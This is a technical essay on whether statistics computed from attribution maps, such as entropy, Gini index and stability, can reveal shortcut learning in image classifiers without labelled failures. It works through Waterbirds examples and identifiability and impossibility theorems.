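# Can attribution map statistics warn of shortcut learning without labelled test failures?

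## Shortcuts, attribution maps and the statistics computed from them

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a feature, such as the grass behind a cow, that correlates with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Attribution maps, a common tool for inspecting models, score each part of an input (such as a pixel or a word) by how much it contributed to the output. People mostly look at these maps one at a time, but they can also compute statistics from them, such as how concentrated the scores are or how much they move when the input changes slightly. Computing these attribution statistics doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an unusual value might warn that a model relies on a shortcut before anyone has collected and labelled examples of the model failing.

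### A bird classifier that relies on the background

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image collection that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They combined photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes, and the model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *ExMap* (2024) lists gulls, pelicans and mallards as waterbirds, and describes the water backgrounds as oceans and natural lakes and the land backgrounds as bamboo or broadleaf forest. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature, because its relation to the label holds both in training and in later use. The background is the shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data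 but not in the conditions where the model should work.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, state the distinction formally. Split the input into two parts, $x^c$ and $x^s$, and write $y$ for the label. Then $x^c$ is core and $x^s$ is spurious if

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

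Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the relation between two data distributions. A lake in the background would be a good cue for waterbirds if they were always on water.

Ordinary test accuracy hides shortcut learning because the test images usually come from the same mixture as the training images. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' network reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds, but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups defined by bird type and background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Misclassifying every image in a group that made up the same share of a test set would lower average accuracy by about 1.2 points. In the same paper, training with a strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group, while stopping training early gave 93.8% and 6.7%. Across the three models,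 average accuracy varied by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by 53. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, since the standard model classified every training image correctly.

The same thing happens in a toy problem from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), where a network must tell moons from stars. In the training images, an object's position correlates with its category, and stars have more white pixels. Rules based on shape, white pixel count or position each solve the training set and any test set with the same correlations. A standard fully connected network learned position. Only systematically different images can separate the rules. For example, pixel counting fails when object sizes are randomised. A developer without labelled failures has no labelled images of this kind.

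### Four ways to make an attribution map

Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for one class on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$. An attribution method returns a contribution $a_i$ for each $x_i$, and these contributions, arranged in the shape of the input, form the map. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) remark in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that, for classification, the class explained is usually the correct one. Choosing the correct class requires a label, so a label-free method has to explain the class that the model predicted.

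The simplest map consists of input gradients, $a_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$, often taken as absolute values. One backward pass through the network computes them all. A large value means that the score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel, but it doesn't measure how much the pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows the difference with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets zero attribution, although the whole output is due to it.

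Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy, add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for images, often a black picture) to the actual input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The contributions sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the one-variable network with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half and $x$ gets $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full credit. The attributions depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the baseline (0, 0) splits the credit evenly and the baseline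 (1, 0) gives all of it to $x_2$. The method can also miss a shortcut, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. With a black baseline, a black mark in the corner of a photograph gets no attribution, however much the model depends on it.

Grad-CAM works on an inner layer of an image network instead of on the pixels. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each responding to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, then add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero:

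$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. For the networks they used, the result is a map of 14 × 14 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the picture. Such a map shows regions that speak for the class, and a small tag may blur into its surroundings.

Perturbation methods need no gradients; they change the input and record what the score does. Occlusion sets one feature to zero and takes the drop in score as its attribution. Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the grey patch matters a good deal here: only larger patches brought out the main subject of their example picture. Occlusion also goes wrong when two features each suffice on their own, as bird and background may do in most Waterbirds images, because removing either one alone barely changes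 the score. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, deals with this by averaging over every set $S$ of other features that might be present:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ present. An exact calculation takes $2^N$ evaluations, hopeless beyond about 20 features. SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, includes an approximation that fits a weighted linear regression to the scores of randomly masked inputs. Somebody still has to decide what an absent feature looks like. A fixed value, a draw from other data and a draw that fits the remaining features give different answers whenever features correlate, and the first two can produce inputs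 unlike anything in the training data.

### From a map to a number

Most concentration statistics start by discarding the signs and rescaling the scores to sum to one, $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$. Evidence for the class and evidence against it then count alike. Attribution entropy is the Shannon entropy of the result,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

with $p_i \log_2 p_i$ taken as 0 where $p_i = 0$. It runs from 0 bits, when one cell holds everything, to $\log_2 N$ bits for a perfectly even map. A 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map therefore cannot exceed 7.6 bits, while a pixel map of a 224 × 224 image can reach 15.6, and raw entropies from the two are not comparable.

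The Gini index, familiar from the study of income inequality, goes the other way: high means concentrated. Sort the shares from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(N)}$. In the form that Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)} \, \frac{N - k + \tfrac12}{N} .$$

The Gini index is 0 for an even map and $1 - 1/N$ for a map with everything in one cell. Hurley and Rickard set out six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, tested fifteen measures, and found that only the Gini index had all six. One property is that duplicating every entry should leave the measure unchanged. Entropy fails this because the duplication adds one bit. Another is that adding empty cells should count as more concentration, but it leaves entropy unchanged. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani,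 Chen and colleagues (2018) applied the Gini index to the absolute values of attributions. The top-$k$ share, which is the sum of the $k$ largest $p_i$, is cruder than either the Gini index or entropy. It is easy to explain, but someone must choose $k$. All three measures ignore where on the map the scores lie.

Stability compares two maps, $A$ and $B$, from slightly different versions of an input. The usual measure is the Spearman rank correlation. Replace every score by its rank, write $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ for the ranks, and compute

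$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(R(A), R(B)\big)}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}} .$$

For text, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets negative correlations to zero and adds a second measure, the overlap between the top-scoring halves of the words. High rank correlations can mislead. *A Note about* (2018), a comment on an earlier test of attribution methods, points out that if two maps share many zero entries, as black borders would cause, the ties raise the correlation. Two otherwise random maps with the same half of their entries at zero already score above 0.8. Low values are ambiguous too, because pure noise in the attributions drives the expected correlation towards zero, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves.

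A stricter notion of stability bounds the worst case. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, call an attribution method $g$ locally robust at $x$ if $\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert \le \lambda \lVert x' - x\rVert$ for every $x'$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x$. The attribution maps of ordinary networks can be unstable by either standard. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that two similar inputs with the same prediction can have very different maps. The paper also notes that a large difference need not mean that the attribution method is broken, because a gradient map describes the network at one point and the altered input is another point.

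The last statistic compares a map with what is normal. Average the rescaled maps of a reference set, cell by cell, into a profile $q$, and take the distance

$$D = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - q_i| ,$$

which is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no cell in common. Other distances serve equally well. A profile of this kind makes sense only where position $i$ means the same thing in every input, as in a table of patient data or in aligned scans. For free photographs one compares a summary such as $H$ with its average and spread over the reference set.

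An image of 4 × 4 cells shows how these measures behave. The bird fills a block of four cells, and the other twelve are background, one of which contains a photographer's tag. Suppose a model's attribution is spread evenly over the cells it relies on, and let the profile $q$ be the attribution of a model that relies only on the bird.

| Attribution lies on | Entropy (bits) | Gini index | Top-4 share | Distance from the bird profile |
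|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tag (1 cell) | 0 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| the bird (4 cells) | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| everything except the bird (12 cells) | 3.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| half on the bird, half on the tag | 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

The entropy of a model that relies on the core feature lies between those of the two shortcuts. An alarm for high entropy therefore catches reliance on the background but misses reliance on the tag, while an alarm for low entropy catches only the tag. Setting thresholds on both sides would require knowing roughly how large the bird is, and would still miss a model that divides its attribution equally between bird and tag, because its entropy is exactly that of the sound model. The distance from the profile separates every case, but only because the profile came from a model known to be sound. If the reference model had relied on the tag, a model relying on the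 tag would score 0 and one relying on the bird would score 1.

Stability does no better in this picture. If the bird moves one cell to the right and the tag stays in its corner, the map of the model that relies on the tag does not change, so its rank correlation is 1. The map of the model that relies on the bird moves with the bird. Only two of its four cells overlap with the old ones, so the correlation falls to one third. A one-cell move is large in such a small picture, but the direction of the effect is general, because a shortcut that stays in one place keeps the map steady.

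The choice of attribution method can change these numbers as much as the choice of model does. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign everything to $x_1$, so the attributions have an entropy of 0 bits. Shapley values assign one half to each variable, which gives an entropy of 1 bit.

### Three things a statistic might predict

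Studies of attribution statistics test them against three different outcomes, and success with one says little about the others.

Shortcut reliance is a property of the model: how far its output depends on the spurious feature. The direct measure is an intervention, for instance the share of predictions that flip when an experimenter swaps the background and leaves the bird alone. Many studies use worst-group accuracy instead. With groups $g$ formed from each combination of label and spurious attribute, this is

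$$\min_g \; P(\text{prediction} = y \mid g).$$

It is a less direct measure, because a model can do poorly on a group for other reasons, such as hard images or too few training examples.

Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual estimate sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big| ,$$

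where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ predictions with accuracy $\text{acc}_b$ and mean confidence $\text{conf}_b$. Consider a model that goes by the background alone and reports 95% confidence on every picture. On test images where 95% of the birds are in their usual surroundings, it is right 95% of the time and its calibration error is zero. Reliance on the shortcut is total all the same.

Failure under distribution shift is the loss of accuracy on data that differ from the training data:

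$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on familiar data} - \text{accuracy on the new data}.$$

If the new pictures show both kinds of bird equally often on land and on water, the background-only model's accuracy drops from 95% to 50% and its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.45, so all three problems appear together. They can also occur separately. If the new pictures are merely darker, with every bird still in its usual place, the background-only model may lose no accuracy, while a model that relies on fine detail of the plumage gets worse. A statistic that flags only the second model would be a correct warning of failure under shift, but it would not reveal the first model's shortcut.

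Studies also differ in whether they assess whole models or single inputs. Some compare models and report a correlation between the statistic and a measure such as worst-group accuracy. Others score each input and report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### What a label-free method may still use

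Strictly speaking, a label-free warning is one raised without labelled examples of the model failing. It may still rely on a good deal of other help.

Training labels are the least demanding kind to require because the developer already has them. Barsbey and colleagues describe several methods that counter shortcuts using only these labels, including two-stage procedures that give less weight to the examples a network learns first. These methods depend on assumptions about which features networks learn easily. Barsbey and colleagues found those assumptions unreliable, because changing the learning rate (the step size of training) altered accuracy on test data without the shortcut by as much as 50%.

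A trusted reference set is a collection of inputs or models that someone has judged to be normal. The set may have no labels, but it still depends on that judgement. If it contains the shortcut, as in the 4 × 4 picture, the alarm flags cases without the shortcut and passes cases with it.

Shortcut or group annotations identify the spurious feature and the examples that have it. Sagawa and colleagues' training method needs a group label for every training image. Later work used far fewer labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports 89.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with group labels for 988 images, against 88.7% for a method that used labels for all 182,637. Outlines of the object also belong at this level, because they show which attribution falls on the background. Exact outlines for every image are expensive,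 but *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a foreground and background detector on 287 images with coarse, patch-level labels. Barsbey and colleagues took the outlines from an existing segmentation network, which relied on labels that others had made for an earlier project.

A person who looks at the maps provides the same knowledge informally. They can see that a heatmap lies on the water rather than the duck, which no statistic in the table above shows. Selvaraju and colleagues report that their maps let even untrained people pick the stronger of two networks that made identical predictions.

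Labelled failures can also enter a method without being reported, when researchers choose a threshold, an attribution setting or the direction of the alarm by checking which choice works best. This is easy to do with Waterbirds because its validation set, the part meant for such choices, shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. Half of its images are therefore labelled cases in which the background suggests the wrong kind of bird.

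## What theory says can be inferred without labelled failures

A warning about shortcut learning is correct only if the model relies on a certain feature and that feature is spurious. A developer can test for reliance without knowing any correct answers, for example by swapping image backgrounds and checking whether the model's predictions change. Whether the feature is spurious depends on the conditions in which people will use the model, so even a complete account of the model's inner workings would not settle it. Theorems limit what a developer can infer about both reliance and spuriousness, but each theorem depends on premises that can fail when the developer has extra knowledge.

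### Two worlds that produce the same data

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm can tell spurious features from core ones given only inputs and labels pooled from several environments. An environment is a set of data-collection conditions, such as one hospital or one year. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, so that the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment. Barsbey and colleagues instead define a core feature by a fixed probability of the feature given the label, but the two definitions agree in the following example.

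Take two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pooled data contain these cases:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| equals $Y$ | equals $Y$ | 0.6375 |
| equals $Y$ | differs | 0.1125 |
| differs | equals $Y$ | 0.2125 |
| differs | differs | 0.0375 |

Overall, $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ 85% of the time. Two worlds, each with two equally large environments, could produce these shares. In world A, $X_1$ is the core feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In world B, $X_2$ is the core feature and agrees 85% of the time in both, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The features' errors are independent given the label, so both features agree with it in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of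 the pooled cases in either world. A model that relies on $X_2$ has learned a shortcut in world A and the core feature in world B.

More pooled data would not help. Labelled errors would not help either, since a model that follows $X_2$ is wrong on 15% of the labelled cases in both worlds.

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to any such mixture of environments: some other process, in which a formerly spurious feature causes the label, generates the same joint distribution. With a single invariant feature $x_v$ and spurious features $x_s$, the proof factors the distribution in a different order:

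$$P(x_v, x_s, y) = P(x_s)\,P(y \mid x_s)\,P(x_v \mid y, x_s).$$

The right-hand side describes a process that draws the spurious features $x_s$ first, then the label given $x_s$, then the old invariant feature given both. This process produces the original distribution, but in it $x_s$ causes the label. When there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them.

Lin and colleagues also built both worlds from coloured handwritten digits. In ColoredMNIST, the digit's shape is the core feature and its colour is the shortcut. Their own variant, MCOLOR, reverses these roles. Standard training reached training accuracies of 86.4% and 86.3% on the two datasets. In the test data, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

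| Training method | Test accuracy, shape core | Test accuracy, colour core |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Extra weight on a biased network's errors | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| True environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Of the methods that trained without environment labels, none did well in both worlds.

Attribution statistics have the same ambiguity. Training computes a network from pooled data and random numbers, and an attribution method computes a map from the network and an input. If the pooled data have the same distribution in worlds A and B, so do the networks, the maps and any statistics computed from them. An alarm that correctly goes off for 90% of the networks relying on $X_2$ in world A therefore also goes off for 90% of those in world B, where the reliance is harmless.

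An assumption about which features tend to be spurious can settle which feature is the shortcut. The method that inferred environments comes from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021). It trains a reference model by standard training, splits the training data so that the relation between this model's outputs and the labels differs as much as possible between the two parts, and then trains a new model to ignore features whose relation to the label varies between them. Creager and colleagues prove that, if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, the best split separates the cases where that feature agrees with the label from those where it disagrees. On Waterbirds the method raised worst-group accuracy by 18% over standard training. In MCOLOR the reference model relied most on the core feature, so the method taught the new model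 to ignore that feature. An attribution alarm that treats, say, concentrated maps as suspicious relies on the same sort of assumption.

Side information is a safer way out. Suppose each example comes with a further variable $Z$, such as the time or place of a photograph. Write $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ for the uncertainty that remains about the label, and $\rho(Z)$ for a way of dividing the data by $Z$. Lin and colleagues' method finds the invariant features if two conditions hold (along with some technical assumptions):

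$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for each spurious feature } X_s^k \text{ and some } \rho.$$

$Z$ must add no information about the label once the core features are known, and every spurious feature's relationship to the label must vary with $Z$. In the two-feature example, a record of which environment each case came from meets both conditions, because the core feature is equally reliable in every environment while the spurious feature's reliability varies.

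A variable made from the inputs and labels themselves breaks the first condition. In a simulation where the strength of the shortcut depended on one of two map coordinates, accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% when $Z$ was that coordinate, 16.8% when $Z$ was the other coordinate, and 26.0% when $Z$ was the input. For a fixed model, an attribution map for the predicted class depends only on the input, so sorting examples by their attribution maps cannot replace a record of where they came from.

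Imperfect side information still helped on real photographs. The task was to recognise smiling in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut. Standard training reached 47.6% in the worst test environment. Using seven other annotations, such as eyeglasses and youth, as $Z$ raised this to 67.3%, and a method given the gender labels reached 75.0%. Using only one annotation gave no gain.

### How much the environments must differ

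Having several environments is no guarantee that they differ in a useful way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work this out for a linear model with Gaussian noise. The input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are core and determine the label up to noise. In environment $e$ the spurious part is

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\, Y + \text{noise},$$

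where the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ gives the strength with which each spurious feature follows the label. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same everywhere, the data have the same distribution in every environment, any set of $k$ directions passes for invariant, and no amount of data helps. A hundred hospitals that all put the same tag on scans of the same disease therefore count as one.

If the strengths do vary, they have to vary in enough directions. Suppose there are two shortcuts, a tag and a background, with strengths 2 and 1 in one hospital and 3 and 2 in another. Each varies on its own, but the tag minus the background follows the label with strength 1 in both hospitals and looks just like a core feature. A third hospital with strengths 2 and 3 would expose it. The general condition uses the matrix

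$$F = \sum_{e<e'} \big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}.$$

Barring coincidental cancellations, it is enough for $F$ to have full rank $d-k$, which requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments can suffice if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

The size of the differences determines how much data is necessary. Let $\gamma$ be, roughly, the largest difference between environments for a single spurious feature. If all spurious directions vary to a comparable degree, the critical number of samples per environment is

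$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

with $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments, so halving the differences quadruples the data required. In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them core, and 4 environments, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features found from 20% to 100%. The full-rank condition would have asked for 17 environments. But each simulated feature was either wholly core or wholly spurious, which leaves far fewer candidates to rule out.

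Computation can be an obstacle even with good environments. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where exhaustive search finds the core direction from a moderate number of samples, but any efficient algorithm that did the same would also solve a search problem they assume is hard. This is a worst-case result and depends on that assumption. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best efficient method to reach the same accuracy.

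They also suggest a check that a developer can run beforehand. It measures how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments and takes the median over features. On Waterbirds, the median was 0.22 in a version with a strong shortcut and 0.42 in a version with a weak one, and worst-group accuracy was 74% and 86% respectively. This is weak evidence for the check, because weakening the shortcut should improve worst-group accuracy anyway.

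### Accuracy on new, unlabelled data

A developer who only wants to know whether the model will fail could estimate its accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs directly, without identifying the spurious feature. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this also requires assumptions. Even if the developer knows the training distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the distribution of new inputs $p_t(x)$ exactly, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, determines $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input.

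The "if" direction holds because $p_t(x)$ and $p_t(y \mid x)$ together determine the error of any classifier. For the converse, suppose that two versions of $p_t(y \mid x)$ fit everything the developer knows. A classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more probable under the first version than under the second, and 1 wherever label 1 is less probable, has a higher error under the first version, although the developer's observations are the same.

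Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, but a diagnostic example also shows it. Half of the patients in the training data have a disease. A shadow appears on the scans of 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and the model diagnoses the disease whenever there is a shadow, which makes it 85% accurate. At a new hospital, 73% of scans have the shadow. If the share of sick people among patients with a shadow, and among patients without one, is the same as in the training data, the model's accuracy rises to 87%. If instead 90% of the new hospital's patients are sick, and shadows are as common as before among both the sick and the healthy, its accuracy falls to 81%. The unlabelled scans are consistent with both cases, and attribution maps cannot distinguish them because the maps depend only on the model and the scans.

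The way out is to know what kind of shift has occurred. Under covariate shift, where $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed, the developer can reweight the errors on labelled data from the old distribution:

$$\text{error on new data} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\right].$$

Under label shift, where $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed, the weights are $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$. The covariate-shift formula works only if the old data include every kind of input found in the new data. If waterbirds on land become common, for example, the estimate will depend heavily on the few labelled pictures of them in the old data. The method then needs labelled failures, but they are already in the old data and nobody has to pick them out. Garg and colleagues' own estimator uses the model's confidence. It is provably right in a toy problem where only the strength of the shortcut changes,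 but too optimistic if the core feature's range also narrows.

### What attributions reveal about reliance

None of these results prevents a developer from finding out what the model relies on, since that depends only on the model. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a large class of attribution methods can fail to reveal it. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the sum rule given earlier for integrated gradients, except that it uses the average output over a baseline distribution instead of the output at a single baseline. Linearity means that, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

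Bilodeau and colleagues treat the search for a spurious feature as a hypothesis test. Pick a feature, such as a pixel of a watermark. Under the null hypothesis the output doesn't change when the feature moves by up to $\delta$, and under the alternative it changes by at least $\varepsilon$. A test is any rule $h$ that turns the attributions $\Phi(f)$ into a probability of declaring that the model depends on the feature. Its quality is its performance on the least favourable model of each kind:

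$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \text{null}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \text{alternative}} h(\Phi(f)).$$

By the theorem, $\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$ for every such rule. Flipping a biased coin, without looking at the model, achieves equality, so no rule does better than guessing. These rules include thresholds on the entropy or Gini index of the attribution map.

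The proof bends the model where the test doesn't look. Let $t$ be the brightness of a watermark, with actual value 1 and baseline 0, and compare two models:

$$f_A(t) = 1, \qquad f_B(t) = |2t - 1|.$$

Both functions give 1 at $t=1$ and 1 at $t=0$, so by completeness the attribution is zero for both. But dimming the watermark to 0.9 leaves $f_A$ unchanged and lowers $f_B$ to 0.8. More generally, we can choose any behaviour near the input, then change the slope of a linear piece of the function further away until the attribution takes any desired value. This requires that the baseline distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input and that the model class is flexible enough to contain such functions, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

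The theorem applies to small changes, not to changes that reach all the way to the baseline. But a developer worried about shortcuts often wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears altogether. For $f_B$, the correct answer is zero, because its output is the same at $t=0$ and $t=1$. Interactions between features also complicate this question, as when the bird and the background each suffice on their own.

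The theorem also covers the worst case, and trained networks may behave better than deliberately altered functions. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output varied an unusual amount. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted this about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. Each image feature was a single pixel, however, and one pixel seldom matters by itself, so the image results are weaker evidence about shortcuts as large as a background.

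The theorem does not apply to gradients because they do not use a baseline, and for small enough changes they give a perfect test. For larger changes, the reliable option is to query the model repeatedly with altered inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations detect more than 90% of dependences without false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A developer who already suspects that the model relies on the background can test this with far fewer evaluations by swapping the whole background, which takes one evaluation per altered picture.

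*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete when features are collinear. The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that equally good models exist that rank the correlated features differently. A shortcut correlates with the core feature by definition, so this is the normal situation in shortcut learning. Averaging attributions over $M$ models restores stability, with variance falling as $1/M$, but it spreads credit across the correlated features. The average would give similar credit to the bird and the background even if the model in use relied entirely on the background.

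### Concentration statistics ignore position

Suppose now that the attribution map is perfectly faithful. Entropy and the Gini index still discard the information that would identify a shortcut. If $\pi$ is any rearrangement of the cells of a map, then

$$H(p_{\pi(1)}, \dots, p_{\pi(N)}) = H(p_1, \dots, p_N),$$

because the terms of a sum can come in any order. The Gini index doesn't change either, since its formula starts by sorting the shares. The same goes for the top-$k$ share and for everything else that depends only on the sorted values.

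Attribution spread evenly over $m$ of $N$ cells has an entropy of $\log_2 m$ bits and a Gini index of $1 - m/N$, wherever those cells are. On a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map, attribution spread evenly over 20 cells has an entropy of 4.32 bits and a Gini index of 0.90, whether the cells cover a bird or a tag. In the 16-cell example of the previous section, the statistics differed between the tag and the bird only because the tag covered fewer cells.

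Comparing the entropy of two models' attribution maps doesn't show whether the lower-entropy model relies on a shortcut. If one model relies on the whole bird, a model with lower entropy may rely on the beak, which would be fine, or on a tag the size of a beak. Statistics that use the arrangement of the cells, such as the number of separate patches, can distinguish scattered from compact attribution, but they can't distinguish a compact tag from a compact beak.

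Concentration can therefore indicate a shortcut only where shortcuts are consistently larger or consistently smaller than core features. The maps can't establish whether this is true, so it has to be known from another source.

### A shortcut inside the reference set

The remaining option is to look for departures from normal. Suppose an alarm computes any statistic at all, including one that uses position, and its threshold is set so that it goes off for a fraction $\alpha$ of the reference set. If a fraction $c$ of the reference inputs contain the shortcut, then

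$$\alpha = c\,P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{shortcut}) + (1-c)\,P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no shortcut}),$$

and since the second term cannot be negative,

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{shortcut}) \le \frac{\alpha}{c}.$$

As long as later inputs with the shortcut resemble those in the reference set, the alarm catches at most $\alpha/c$ of them, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate and $c$ is the share of the reference set with the shortcut. For example, 95% of waterbirds in the Waterbirds training images are on water. If all the waterbirds in those images form the reference set, an alarm with a 1% false alarm rate goes off for at most 1.05% of waterbirds on water, whichever statistic it uses. The limit is 10% if a tenth of the reference set has the shortcut, and there is no limit if 1% or less has it. Departures from normal can therefore reveal rare shortcuts, such as a mark that an attacker has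 put on a few training images, but hardly ever the common ones that a model learns from most of its data.

The same bound applies when the reference consists of models instead of inputs. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same shortcut. When they do, a network that relies on it looks normal compared with the others.

The bound doesn't cover pictures without the shortcut. The alarm may well go off for a waterbird on land, which would be a useful warning because a model that relies on the background will probably misclassify it. So a detector can predict individual errors well without revealing the reliance that causes them.

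### What outside knowledge makes possible

If someone has checked that the reference set is free of the shortcut, $c$ is zero and the bound no longer applies. How many shortcut cases an alarm catches then depends on how much the statistic differs between those cases and normal ones. The alarm still doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a harmless novelty such as a new scanner.

With data from several environments, a developer can answer the two questions separately. Changing a feature and watching the output shows whether the model relies on it. Comparing how often the feature agrees with the label in each environment shows whether the relation is stable. If the network in the two-feature example relies on $X_2$, the agreement rates to compare are 80% and 90% in the two environments of world A, and 85% in both environments of world B. With about 100 labelled cases per environment, the gap in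 world A is two standard errors. A gap half as wide would need about 400 cases per environment to reach the same level. The developer needs only ordinary labels and doesn't have to select cases on which the model fails. However, the developer must be able to identify the feature and measure it in every case, which is easy for a hospital tag and hard for a faint texture.

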